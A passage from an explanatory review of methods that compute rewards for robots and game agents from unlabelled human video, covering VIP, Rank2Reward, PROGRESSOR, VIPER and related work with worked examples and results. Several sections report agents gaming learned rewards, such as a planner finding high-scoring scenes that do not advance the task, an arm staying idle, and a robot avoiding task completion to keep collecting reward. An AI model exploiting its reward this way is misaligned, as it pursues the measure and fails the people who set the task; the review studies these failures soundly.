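The network has to ignore angle and background to match images from the same moment, which look different but show the same state. It also has to separate images from neighbouring moments, which look almost identical, so it must represent what changed, such as the amount of liquid in the cup. Nobody labels any clip as a success or failure.

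For a pouring task, Sermanet and colleagues used about an hour of footage. Twenty minutes showed people pouring, another 20 showed them doing other things with cups and bottles, and the last 20 showed robot arms handling cups. A robot then watched one video of a person pouring liquid and learned to pour beads. At each moment its reward depended on the distance x between the numbers for its own camera image and those for the corresponding frame of the video:

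reward = −a x² − b √(k + x²)

Here a, b and k are constants, and k is very small. The squared term is steep when the robot is far from the target but flattens as the robot gets close. The second term keeps a nearly constant slope there, so it still rewards precision.

The robot poured consistently after ten rounds of ten attempts. With a different human video it took 20 rounds. When Sermanet and colleagues trained the network on single camera views, the robot failed, even though that network had performed tolerably in a separate test. In that test it misjudged features of the scene, such as the tilt of the container, 24.3% of the time, against 21.4% for the two-view network. A representation can evidently describe a scene fairly well and still be useless as a reward. The method also needs two synchronised views, which rules out nearly all video on the internet, as Sermanet and colleagues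 acknowledge. Their network started from one that other researchers had trained on labelled photographs.

Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, used ordinary uploads of three Atari games in which points are so rare that random play almost never earns any. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the first reward is about 100 steps from the start. They tried Stadie and colleagues' approach but made no progress with it on the long recordings.

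Aytar and colleagues trained a network on three videos per game, using two tasks that need no labels. The network had to estimate how far apart in time two frames were, choosing from six ranges, and how far apart a frame and a snippet of sound were. Sound helped because Atari games make distinctive noises when a player jumps or picks up a key. The researchers then took one video and placed a checkpoint at every sixteenth frame. The agent received a reward of 0.5 each time its screen came close enough, as measured by the network, to one of the next two checkpoints, and nothing otherwise.

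| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent without demonstrations | 2,500 | 0 | 4,234 |
| Earlier agent with demonstrations that included actions and rewards | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Average human | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Agent with the checkpoint reward only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Agent with the checkpoint reward and the game's own score | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |
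| High scores listed for the YouTube videos | 6,100–242,900 | 27,334–114,000 | 101,500–101,800 |

An agent that never saw the score beat the average human at all three games. This is strong evidence that a reward computed from footage of someone else playing can guide an agent through a long task. It is weaker evidence for settings such as kitchens, because an Atari game looks much the same on every screen and the player in the footage has the same body as the agent. *Go-Explore* (2019) tackled the same kind of problem with a new exploration method instead of human footage, and reported solving *Montezuma's Revenge*.

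Researchers working with real robots have since looked for a separate remedy for each missing piece. For the missing actions, one method infers a code for whatever changed between successive frames and treats it as an action, although *See Once, Then Act* (2025) says such codes still capture meaning with limited consistency. For the different body, some teams edit the video to replace the human with a drawn robot, as *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (2026) describes. Two other approaches listed in *EasyMimic* (2026) are extracting information that does not depend on the body, such as a reward function or a plan, and aligning human and robot recordings in a shared representation. *EasyMimic* itself uses alignment and trains a policy, as much of the recent work does. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) stays with reinforcement learning, as Stadie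 and colleagues did.

### Copying the person or sharing the goal

Aytar and colleagues suggest that their method can be seen as learning a reward function that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. If so, it would be a form of inverse reinforcement learning and would reveal something about what the demonstrator wanted. But a reward for resembling someone is highest when the agent copies them exactly, which may not be the best way to achieve that person's goal.

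Suppose a cook taps her spoon on the pot out of habit, so that tapping takes up 10% of her footage, while a learner taps in 2% of its own. Given equal amounts of footage from both, an ideal discriminator of the original kind gives a probability of 10 / (10 + 2), or 0.83, that a tapping image shows the cook. With this probability as the reward, tapping is rewarded highly until the learner does it as often as she does, when the reward drops to 0.5. If a finished dish also appears in 10% of the cook's footage, but the learner works so fast that one appears in 20% of its own, the reward for an image of a finished dish is only 10 / (10 + 20), or 0.33. The discriminator cannot distinguish a habit from a purpose, and the learner's reward falls when it succeeds more often than the cook.

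Domain confusion does not stop a learner from being rewarded for copying a cook's irrelevant habit, such as tapping her spoon, because it removes only the features that distinguish her setting from the learner's. Known failures can help. If the cook also taps her spoon when the dish burns, tapping no longer separates success from failure and loses much of its reward. The labels in Stadie and colleagues' method make it less attractive for internet video, but they are also its best source of information about the goal.

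Leike and colleagues argue that, in the longer term, imitation alone is unlikely to match other ways of training agents. They point out that much of what people do depends on intuition and planning that barely show in their actions. They also suspect that a learned reward function may carry over to new situations more easily than learned behaviour. They cite Aytar and colleagues' agents as an example of imitators that outdo people mainly through speed and consistency.

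*Private Eye* is the cleanest test of that account because its four videos have almost the same score. The agent averaged about 97% of that score, which is well above the average human but below the people in the videos. The comparison favours the people in the videos, because the agent's score is an average over 200 games and each video is a single recording that somebody chose to upload. For the other two games, the videos' scores vary too much to support a conclusion.

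There are good replies to Leike and colleagues, and they depend on how the reward is built. The pouring robot's reward compares its images with the human's moment by moment, so a robot that poured twice as fast would lose reward. Aytar and colleagues' checkpoints must be reached in order but not at set times, and the agent can choose its own moves between them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it learned to time its jumps over an enemy better while still following the expert's route. The demonstration can also guide the agent without setting the standard it is judged by. Adding the game's own score to the reward raised the agent's result by 56% in *Montezuma's Revenge* and by 40% in *Pitfall!*. This supports using footage to get an agent started, but it also shows how much of the players' goal the checkpoints missed.

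Even a flawless copy of the visible behaviour can miss the point when the demonstrator knows something that the camera doesn't record. Ortega (2024), in *How to translate third-person into first-person?*, an unfinished technical note, treats the demonstrator's intention and private knowledge as a hidden variable θ that affects both the action x and the outcome y. The video shows how often y follows when the demonstrator chooses x:

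P(y | x) = the sum of P(θ | x) × P(y | x, θ) over every θ

The learner needs to know what follows when it chooses x itself, without knowing θ:

P(y | do(x)) = the sum of P(θ) × P(y | x, θ) over every θ

Suppose a cook tastes each soup off camera and adds salt only to the bland half. Every soup she salts on film turns out well, so P(good | salt) is 1. A learner that salts half its soups at random adds salt as often as she does, but only half of the soups it salts turn out well, so its probability is 1/2. The mistake would show up in a reward for the soup's taste but not in a reward for looking like the cook. Ortega concludes that imitation cannot work purely from data, because the learner has to supply an explanation of why the demonstrator acted. If the learner can see everything the demonstrator relied on, as is roughly the case in an Atari game, the two probabilities are equal and copying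 is safe.

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested directly whether robots can pursue a demonstrator's purpose by other means. They built a benchmark with more than 50 tasks and over 20,000 pairs of human and robot recordings. In one task, a robot watches a person steep a tea bag and then has to act in a scene at one of four levels of difference:

| Level | What the robot finds | What it has to reproduce |
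|---|---|---|
| L0 | The same objects in the same places | The motion |
| L1 | The same objects, rearranged | The final state of the objects |
| L2 | Loose tea leaves instead of a bag | The task of making tea |
| L3 | No tea, but matcha powder, which needs mixing | The purpose |

The robot is not told which level it faces. Across nine current models, performance held steady from L0 to L2 and fell sharply at L3. On tasks absent from training, every model succeeded less than 13% of the time. Ten paired human and robot demonstrations of a new task brought large gains, but a robot trained on those pairs is no longer learning only from watching a person.

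Zhou and colleagues take the collapse to mean that the models follow what people do and not what they intend. That is plausible, but a robot may also fail at L3 because it knows the purpose and cannot turn it into unfamiliar movements. Some models received a written caption stating the intent of the task instead of the video, and they did worse than the models that watched. These models are policies, and the benchmark does not test whether a reward function learned from the same videos would give the matcha a good score.

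The clip doesn't show why the person wanted tea, so when Zhou and colleagues designed the task, they also had to decide that matcha was an acceptable substitute.

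## Rewards computed from unlabelled human video

Sermanet and colleagues' pouring robot needed a video of the task it was learning, and it lost reward whenever it got ahead of the person in the video. A more useful reward function would score scenes from many tasks and let the robot find its own way to the goal. Researchers have computed such functions from video in two main ways. Some use the order of the frames as a label, assuming that later frames are closer to the goal. Others train a model to predict what comes next in videos of competent behaviour, then reward an agent for behaving as the model predicts.

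### Counting the steps that remain

A video of someone making coffee usually ends with a cup of coffee. If each step before that gets a reward of −1, the value of a frame is minus the number of steps left. The first frame of a ten-step clip has a value of −10 and the last has 0. A network that learns to predict these values from images can supply a *progress reward*, which estimates how far a task has advanced.

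Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, built the best-known reward of this kind, VIP. They trained a network φ on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video of people going about everyday activities. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists stands for the time between the two images. A user then gives the robot an image g of the result they want, such as an open cupboard. When the robot's camera image changes from oₜ to oₜ₊₁, its reward is the amount by which the distance to g has shrunk:

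reward = ‖φ(oₜ) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(oₜ₊₁) − φ(g)‖

If the distance goes from 8 to 6, then up to 7, then down to 3, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4. They add up to 5, the difference between the first distance and the last. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, a robot therefore gains nothing by moving back and forth.

To train φ, Ma and colleagues treated each clip as somebody's attempt to reach its last frame. Working out that person's policy directly would require a record of their actions, which video lacks. *Fenchel duality*, a technique from optimisation theory, turns the problem into a related one about the value function, and the actions drop out. (This step assumes that an action always has the same result in the same situation.) The resulting procedure pulls the first and last frames of a clip together, while pushing the frames towards the rule

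distance to the goal now = 1 + γ × distance to the goal one frame later

The rule stops the network from giving every image the same numbers and makes the distance shrink smoothly along the clip. Smoothness matters because a robot that follows the reward can get stuck wherever the distance briefly rises. Any stretch of a video can serve as a clip, so a frame from the middle of a recipe becomes the goal for the frames shortly before it.

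Ma and colleagues first tested VIP in a simulated kitchen, on 12 tasks seen from three camera positions. A planning program tried sequences of movements in the simulator and looked for those with the highest reward. It succeeded about 30% of the time, and 44% when it could try more sequences. With rewards from other image networks, a larger search often made the results worse, because the planner found scenes that scored well without advancing the task. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, an agent trained with VIP's rewards succeeded 40% of the time. When Ma and colleagues kept VIP's description of the images but rewarded the agent only for finishing the task, it never succeeded, so the frequent small rewards evidently made learning possible.

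The researchers collected about 20 demonstrations of each of four tasks by steering a real robot arm. The robot learned to copy these demonstrations, either weighting every movement equally or giving more weight to movements with a higher reward. The table shows success rates over ten attempts. R3M is another network trained on Ego4D, but its training also used written descriptions of the videos.

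| Task | VIP's images, equal weights | VIP's images, weighted by VIP's reward | R3M's images, weighted by R3M's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Place a melon | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% |

The improvement on the towel task, from two successes to nine, is unlikely to be luck, even with only ten attempts. When Ma and colleagues trained VIP on the robot's own demonstrations instead of human video, the robot failed at every task. The network had therefore learned something about progress from the human video that it could not learn from 20 robot demonstrations.

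### What a goal image leaves open

In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) used much shorter videos, averaging about four seconds. These were 220,847 crowd-sourced clips of people handling objects, for example pushing a computer mouse from left to right. They tried two ways of measuring distance. One network estimates the number of time steps between two frames. The other adapts Sermanet and colleagues' method to a single camera by matching frames from nearly the same moment.

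Estimating the number of steps has the advantage that the answer can depend on direction. Knocking over a cup of coffee takes a moment, but getting back to a full cup takes much longer. An ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, such as the one VIP uses, is the same in both directions.

The estimates were crude, off by an average of about one and a half seconds on four-second clips that the network had not seen in training. Alakuijala and colleagues argue that the order of the scenes matters more than the exact times. A robot may be half as fast as a person, but a robot with its gripper on the drawer handle is still closer to opening the drawer than one with its gripper in mid-air. They also found that a network's accuracy on human clips did not predict how well a robot would learn from it, so a developer cannot choose the best reward model by testing candidates on human video alone.

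In simulation, Alakuijala and colleagues gave a robot arm a reward of 1 for success and subtracted the remaining distance at each step. Rewarding the change in distance had worked less well for them. With the success reward alone, the arm needed ten times as much practice to learn to push a puck as it did when the reward also included the single-camera version of the learned distance. It needed more than 18 times as much to learn to open a drawer, although for this task the researchers had also supplied an intermediate goal image showing the gripper at the handle.

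The results were much weaker without the success reward. The arm learned to close a drawer, but on the pushing task it moved its gripper to the place shown in the goal image and ignored the puck. Alakuijala and colleagues explain that the parts of a scene that the actor controls directly predict elapsed time very well, so a distance function can easily depend mainly on them. A person's hand moves throughout a clip, while the object may move only near the end.

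A goal image shows everything that was in front of the camera without marking the part the user cares about. If a user photographs a full cup with the robot's arm beside it, a robot can come close to matching the photograph by putting its arm in the right place, without filling the cup. The user also has to choose the goal. The human footage is used only to estimate which scenes are closer to that goal, so these rewards contain less information about what people want than the amount of video used might suggest.

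### Interruptions, and rewards that use only order

Counting steps also goes wrong when people interrupt a task. Suppose a woman makes coffee in ten steps, so the first frame has a value of −10. The next morning she answers the phone halfway through, which adds five steps. The first frame now has a value of −15, although the kitchen looks the same. A network that sees both clips equally often and minimises the squared error will predict −12.5. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, point out that an interruption lowers the value of every scene before it. Scenes after it keep their values, so the reward exaggerates the progress between the scenes before and after the interruption. If people often check their phones while the kettle heats up, a robot will get too much reward for moving on to the next step.

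Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, avoid counting steps and ask only which of two frames comes later. Their network gives each frame s a score u(s), and they train it to make the following probability as high as possible whenever frame A comes after frame B in a clip:

P(A is later than B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

This is the formula for noisy rationality with β = 1 and two options, except that order in time, rather than a person, determines which option is chosen. The phone call leaves the coffee-making scenes in the same order, but it adds some misleading comparisons, because a woman on the phone now ranks above a woman filling the kettle.

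With the opening scene's score set to 0, the probability that a scene s is further along than the start is

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s)))

Using p alone as a guide is risky, because the network has seen only successful attempts and its scores for anything else are more or less arbitrary. Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-walled maze, where the goal is in the corner diagonally opposite the start. The network gave high scores to places that no demonstrator had visited, and always moving towards a higher score did not necessarily lead to the goal. They therefore added a discriminator D, like the one in generative adversarial imitation learning:

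reward = ln p(s) + α × ln(D(s) / (1 − D(s)))

With α = 1, a scene that looks almost finished (p = 0.9) but unlike anything in the videos (D = 0.1) gets −0.11 − 2.20 = −2.3. A scene that seems only moderately advanced (p = 0.6) but could have come from either source (D = 0.5) gets −0.51 + 0 = −0.5. The second scene gets the higher reward, even though the first would score higher on the ranking alone.

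Rank2Reward clearly beat six other methods on four of eight simulated tasks and did worse than the best of them on two. On a real arm, Yang and colleagues compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning, an older method that doesn't use ranking. The older method could reach for a target and push an object, but it failed to push an object round an obstacle, open a drawer or draw. When sweeping objects off a table, it left 60% of them behind. Rank2Reward learned all six tasks, and even the harder ones took less than two hours of practice.

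There is much less evidence for learning from everyday human video. Yang and colleagues also trained the ranking on 20,000 segments from Ego4D and plotted the reward for four held-out clips. The reward generally rose when the goal was the clip's true last frame, but not when it was an unrelated frame. They did not train a robot with this reward, and they describe the difference between human hands and robot arms as an obstacle they have not yet overcome.

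### Correcting the reward during training

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR* (2025), get closer to that aim by training a single progress model that works for many tasks. It receives three images, an initial scene i, a current scene j and a goal g, and estimates how far j lies along the way. During training, the correct answer comes from the frame numbers:

progress = |j − i| / |g − i|

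In a clip that runs from frame 0 to frame 120, frame 30 has a progress of 0.25. The model outputs a bell curve instead of a single number, so that the curve's width can represent uncertainty when the camera shakes or a movement repeats. The reward is the centre of the curve minus a penalty that grows with the width.

An interruption also distorts this measure, but in a different way. The table shows how a five-step phone call earlier or later in the clip changes the measure's value for the scene at the midpoint of the ten-step coffee task.

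| Label for the midpoint scene | No phone call | Phone call earlier | Phone call later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the number of steps to go | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Share of the clip completed | 5/10 = 0.50 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| Rank among the coffee-making scenes | Middle | Middle | Middle |

The share of the clip always starts at 0 and ends at 1, so the phone call no longer affects the opening scene's label, but scenes before and after the call get the wrong label. Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that their model assumes steady progress towards the goal. Stirring a pot, for example, doesn't fit this assumption because the spoon keeps returning to the same place.

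A beginner's clumsy attempts look unlike anything in an expert's video, so the model's scores for them may be badly wrong. Ayalew and colleagues correct the model while the agent practises, using a method they call *push-back*. They repeatedly retrain it to give each scene from the agent's attempts 0.9 times its current score. If each correction worked perfectly, a score of 0.8 would fall to 0.72 after one correction and to 0.28 after ten. They also keep training the model on the expert clips, which counteracts this reduction for scenes that resemble the expert's.

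In simulation, with 100 expert recordings for each of six tasks, the method beat five alternatives on most tasks. At opening a drawer and using a hammer, it surpassed their final results after 10% of the training time. The correction helped most with opening a door and hammering, but it seems to have done harm on the easiest task, reaching for a target, which the agent mastered quickly and then got worse at. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the model kept reducing the agent's rewards when the agent was already behaving much like the expert. Any method that assumes a learner's attempts are worse than the demonstrator's will have this problem once the learner catches up. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses the same measure of progress but a different correction, which pushes the estimates for an agent's attempts towards zero and increases their uncertainty.

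To test the method on human video, Ayalew and colleagues trained the model on about 1.3 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person kitchen recordings. They then recorded 40 robot demonstrations of each of four tasks. Half were deliberate failures, such as missing a drawer handle by a few centimetres or pushing a block only halfway. The robot learned to copy the movements in all 40, giving more weight to those with a higher progress reward. On average it succeeded more often than with rewards from VIP or R3M, which the researchers had retrained on the same kitchen videos. The gap was widest for opening a drawer and pushing a block. For the block, their model's progress estimates also separated good attempts from bad ones most clearly. So a model trained mostly on videos of people succeeding at tasks can sometimes recognise when a robot fails. They did not use push-back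 in this test, since the robot was learning from fixed recordings.

### Rewarding what a video model finds likely

Frame order is useful only if a video has a recognisable end. A video of someone walking or playing table tennis may show skilled behaviour throughout without ever arriving at a goal. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, deal with such cases by rewarding an agent for producing the kind of video that an expert would. They first train a model to predict the next frame of expert videos from the frames before it. The agent then acts, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to what the camera saw next:

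reward = ln p(next frame | earlier frames)

The model in this method, called VIPER, processes a sequence rather than a single image, so it can distinguish a smooth stride from a body frozen in mid-step. It also stays fixed while the agent learns, which avoids the instability of adversarial imitation, where the policy and discriminator train against each other.

Rewarding probable behaviour can favour doing nothing, because that is often the most probable behaviour. When a robot arm is at rest, the model might give a probability of 0.9 to a next frame that shows it still at rest. A grasp can happen in several slightly different ways, so the model might give the frame that follows only 0.4. The rewards are ln 0.9 = −0.11 and ln 0.4 = −0.92. Over ten steps, an arm that never moves gets a total of −1.1, while an arm that makes nine predictable movements and one grasp gets −1.9. The idle arm gets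 the higher reward, even though every expert in the videos picked up the cup.

Escontrela and colleagues had this problem with a simulated robot arm. The arm accelerated slowly in the expert videos, so neighbouring frames were nearly identical, and agents trained on the reward hardly moved. Giving the model only every fourth frame made the movements visible and solved the problem in that case.

Maximising probability alone causes problems beyond standing still. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but practically every real sequence contains about 600 heads and 400 tails. An agent that only maximises probability is like someone who imitates the coin by calling heads every time.

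They therefore aim to match the whole range of expert behaviour. Write p for the probabilities in the video model and q for how often the agent produces each sequence. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, is

KL(q ‖ p) = −(average of ln p over the agent's behaviour) − H(q)

Here H(q) is the *entropy* of the agent's behaviour, which is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and grows as its behaviour becomes more varied. To minimise the divergence, the agent has to maximise the sum of H(q) and the average of ln p.

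Suppose that at some moment experts wait 60% of the time and reach for the cup 40% of the time. For an agent that always waits, ln p averages ln 0.6 = −0.51 and the entropy is 0, for a total of −0.51. For an agent that copies the experts' proportions, ln p averages 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67 and the entropy is 0.67, for a total of 0. Without the entropy, always waiting would score higher.

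The entropy of an agent's experience is hard to compute, so Escontrela and colleagues substitute an exploration bonus. In one version, several models predict what will happen next, and the agent receives a larger bonus where their predictions disagree. The agent's behaviour collapsed without a bonus and improved as the bonus's weight increased. The bonus rewards unfamiliarity of any kind, regardless of what the experts were trying to achieve.

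VIPER came close to expert performance on 15 tasks with simulated bodies and on seven Atari games. On six robot-arm tasks, it outperformed the reference agent, which received a reward only at the rare moments when it succeeded. The videos it learned from showed no people. For the simulated bodies and the Atari games, Escontrela and colleagues first trained agents on the true rewards and then recorded their best episodes. For the robot arms, they recorded a planning program with full knowledge of the scene. They therefore relied on the hand-written objectives and privileged information that the videos were meant to replace, and they acknowledge that such expert footage is not readily available in the real world.

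A further test showed some ability to generalise. A model was trained on videos of two types of robot arm, with 23 tasks for one, 30 for the other and 20 in common. One of the arms then learned a task with a saucepan from the resulting reward, although the model had never been shown a video of that arm doing it. The two arms still differ far less than a gripper and a human hand do.

Another weakness is that a learned likelihood treats everything in the picture as part of the behaviour, including details irrelevant to play. In *Pong*, the expert never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was 0 in every training video. When a learning agent conceded its first point, the scoreboard no longer matched any training video, the reward became unreliable and the agent's play grew erratic. Covering the scoreboard made play more stable. A learned likelihood can also mislead an agent where events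 are hard to predict. Escontrela and colleagues warn that the agent may come to prefer situations in which the model's predictions are confident, even if they are worse for the task. Home videos contain many unpredictable details, such as camera shake and people walking through the shot.

### Following the objects

One way to leave out irrelevant detail is to base the reward on objects. In 2021, Tushar Nagarajan and Kristen Grauman used first-person kitchen video to learn which things people bring together for an activity, such as a knife and a chopping board for cutting a tomato. A simulated household robot earned extra reward for gathering suitable objects before it tried to use them. The extra reward sped up learning but only supplemented the reward for the task itself.

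Verghese and Atkeson reward the way objects move. They collect clips of people doing a task, such as opening a microwave, and use existing vision programs to find the relevant objects and track points on them. A network learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame, given the current image, the points' positions and how much of the clip has elapsed. When the robot attempts the task, the program tracks points on its microwave in the same way and compares their movement with the prediction:

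reward = the sum over all points of max( (predicted · observed) / (‖predicted‖ × ‖observed‖), 0 )

The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of the two movements. It is 1 if they have the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The formula replaces negative values with 0. Suppose the network predicts that a point on the door will move 3 pixels right and 4 up, but the point moves 4 right and 3 up. The similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

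Cosine similarity ignores how far the points move, so a slow robot can earn as much per step as a fast one, and a slight nudge in the right direction scores as well as a firm pull. An interruption in a human clip affects only the predictions for the moments when it happens, because the network never adds up the time left until the end. The robot learns the long-term value of a situation from its own practice.

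In early tests, the robot avoided finishing the task because doing so ended the attempt and the positive rewards. It kept handling the objects instead. Verghese and Atkeson scaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and then subtracted 1, so each additional step earned a negative reward unless the robot's movements matched the predictions perfectly.

They recorded ten demonstrations of each of three tasks by steering a real robot's arm, and trained a starting policy to copy them. The robot then used 100 practice attempts to learn small corrections to that policy, which took between an hour and an hour and a half. The table gives the average success rate over three training runs, with 20 test attempts after each, and the standard deviation between runs.

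| Task | Starting policy | After practice with VIP's reward | After practice with the object-motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% ± 32.1 | 76.7% ± 20.8 |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% ± 14.4 | 73.3% ± 7.6 |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 21.7% ± 10.4 | 56.7% ± 12.6 |

With three runs per task, the individual figures are uncertain, especially for the microwave, but on all three tasks the robot performed worse after practising with VIP's reward than before.

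The recordings suggest why. In one failed attempt, the robot missed the microwave's handle and pulled back anyway. The door had not moved, so the object-motion reward was zero, but VIP still gave some reward for the arm's movement. In one run with the cloth, VIP's reward led the robot to skip picking up the first corner and hold its gripper above the opposite one, where the gripper was in the goal image. The arm that ignored the puck in Alakuijala and colleagues' experiment made the same kind of mistake.

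The comparison has limits, some of which Verghese and Atkeson acknowledge. VIP is a general model that needs only a goal image, whereas they trained a separate network for each task, so specialisation may account for part of their method's advantage. In simulation, with 300,000 practice steps instead of roughly 15,000, VIP did about as well as their method at opening a cabinet but still did worse on the microwave. Its reward may be usable but too noisy for an hour's practice. When they had their network predict the motion of every point in the scene, the reward became much noisier and the robot learned more slowly, which supports the focus on objects. They also tried RoboReward, which uses a vision-language model to rate a whole attempt from 1 to 5. The simulated robot learned more from it than from a plain success signal, but less than from any of the rewards given at every step.

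Verghese and Atkeson describe the predicted movements as the short-term preferences of the people in the videos. This description is generous, because the network learns how a microwave door usually moves when somebody opens it, and would learn a common but pointless movement just as readily. The method also depends on selecting the right clips. They did this by matching language tags in Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS, so the footage was not fully unlabelled. They report that selecting clips with a trained video model also worked, which could extend the method to videos without tags.

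## Pretraining on video before the task is known

Verghese and Atkeson had to pick out clips of microwaves before their robot could learn to open one, and VIP needs an image of the finished result. A company that builds household robots can't supply either at the factory, because it doesn't know what each buyer will want done. Some researchers have therefore asked what a machine can learn from video that would help it learn almost any later task faster.

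### A value function for every intention

An ordinary value function needs a reward, and video has none. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, replace the reward with a possible outcome. Their *intention-conditioned value function* estimates how likely someone in situation s is to reach outcome s₊ while pursuing an intention z:

V(s, s₊, z) = the average, over what might happen, of the sum over t of γᵗ × 1(sₜ = s₊)

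The term 1(sₜ = s₊) is 1 if the outcome occurs at step t and 0 otherwise, and the average assumes that the person pursues z as well as possible. Suppose a woman at the kitchen door would fill the kettle at the third step if she were making coffee. With γ = 0.9, the value for the outcome "kettle just filled" is 0.9³, or 0.73. If she were taking out the rubbish she would never fill it, so the value would be 0. (An outcome that lasts several steps counts several times, so V is not strictly a probability.)

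Given these numbers for every outcome, anybody can work out the value of a situation under any reward function r:

value under r = the sum over every s₊ of r(s₊) × V(s, s₊, z)

If making coffee wets the worktop at step eight (r = −0.5) and fills the cup at step ten (r = 1), its discounted value is −0.22 + 0.35 = 0.13. The video has to show how one event leads to another, but r determines that a wet worktop is bad.

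To train V, the algorithm takes two successive frames, s and s′, and picks an outcome and an intention. In the experiments, each intention is the task of reaching some frame drawn from the data, so its reward r_z is 1 at that frame and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm first estimates whether the step from s to s′ served the intention:

A = r_z(s) + γV(s′, z, z) − V(s, z, z)

Here V(s, z, z) is the value of reaching z for someone who is trying to reach it. If the woman was five steps from her coffee and is now four steps away, A = 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.590 = 0, which is as high as A can be here once the estimates are accurate. If she has turned to answer the phone and is now six steps away, A = 0.9 × 0.531 − 0.590 = −0.11. The algorithm then adjusts V to reduce

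w × (V(s, s₊, z) − 1(s = s₊) − γV(s′, s₊, z))²

The weight w is α when A is at least 0 and 1 − α when A is negative, with α between ½ and 1. The second V in this formula is a slightly older copy, which makes training more stable. With α = 0.9, the step towards the phone gets a weight of 0.1 when the intention is coffee and 0.9 when the intention is to reach the phone. The interruption therefore distorts the estimate less than it distorted a simple count of steps, and it also provides useful data about a different intention.

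A weakness of the rule is that it evaluates a step by where it happened to lead. If a man throws a tea bag across the room and it lands in the bin, the algorithm treats the throw as a good way to reach the bin. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards optimism when outcomes are uncertain, but did not find it a major problem in their experiments.

Despite its name, z is a mathematical device and need not match anything a person intended. For the coffee clip, it might be a frame with a spoon in mid-air, or a frame of a garage from another video. V estimates what would happen if somebody pursued z, and the algorithm doesn't need to infer what the woman in the clip was pursuing.

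### Why the same features suit many rewards

V has three inputs, which makes it awkward to reuse. Ghosh and colleagues therefore build it as a product:

V(s, s₊, z) ≈ φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

Here φ(s) and ψ(s₊) are lists of d numbers that describe the situation and the outcome, and T(z) is a d × d grid of numbers for the intention. Putting this product into the formula for the value under r gives

value under r ≈ φ(s)ᵀ × [T(z) × the sum over every s₊ of r(s₊) ψ(s₊)]

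The expression in square brackets does not depend on s, so it is a list of d weights. A robot that has learned φ from video can represent the value function for a new reward by finding those weights, instead of learning to interpret images from scratch.

Ghosh and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for error. If, for each intention, the squared errors in V add up to at most ε, then for any reward there is a list of weights whose total squared error is at most ε times the sum of r(s₊)². The proof covers every reward function but only the intentions included in training. If these are all "reach this frame", the guarantee doesn't extend to the best policy for someone who wants the kitchen kept quiet all evening, because that goal can't be expressed as reaching a single frame.

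### Mazes, blocks and YouTube

Ghosh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The method used a million frames of earlier movement without actions or rewards, and a quarter as much data with both. The task was to reach one corner. They compared their method with the one in Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (2020), which predicts the missing actions. The table gives average performance for two maze sizes and two collections of recordings, called "diverse" and "play".

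| What the robot learned from | Medium, diverse | Medium, play | Large, diverse | Large, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled data only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Also the unlabelled frames, with guessed actions | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Also the unlabelled frames, through V | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| All the frames with their true actions and rewards | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

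Ghosh and colleagues claim the best result in all four cases, but guessing the actions did equally well in two and was 0.01 ahead in a third. They point out that the maze is an ideal case for guessing, since the same robot produced both kinds of data. When they trained V with only one intention, whatever the recorded robot had been doing, performance fell in the large mazes but not in the medium ones.

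The differences between the methods were clearer when the agents' bodies differed. In a second test, agents of four shapes had to push three blocks into a goal zone. VIP's training method produced useful features from videos of an agent with the same body, but only the intention-conditioned method also worked well with videos of other bodies, where guessing the actions failed completely. A third test used about 90 minutes of YouTube footage for each of four Atari games, including one video filmed by pointing a phone at the screen. An agent then learned from 30 minutes of labelled play, and the pretrained features improved its results by large margins in three of the four games.

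### From Ego4D to a toy kitchen

Bhateja, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training*, applied the method to a real robot arm. Their system, V-PTR, learns in three phases. It first trains V on Ego4D, as VIP did. It then keeps the features φ and continues training on 150,000 recorded steps of robot arms working in toy kitchens, with the actions, task and rewards included in each recording. Finally, it learns a new task in an unfamiliar toy kitchen from ten demonstrations in which a person steered the arm.

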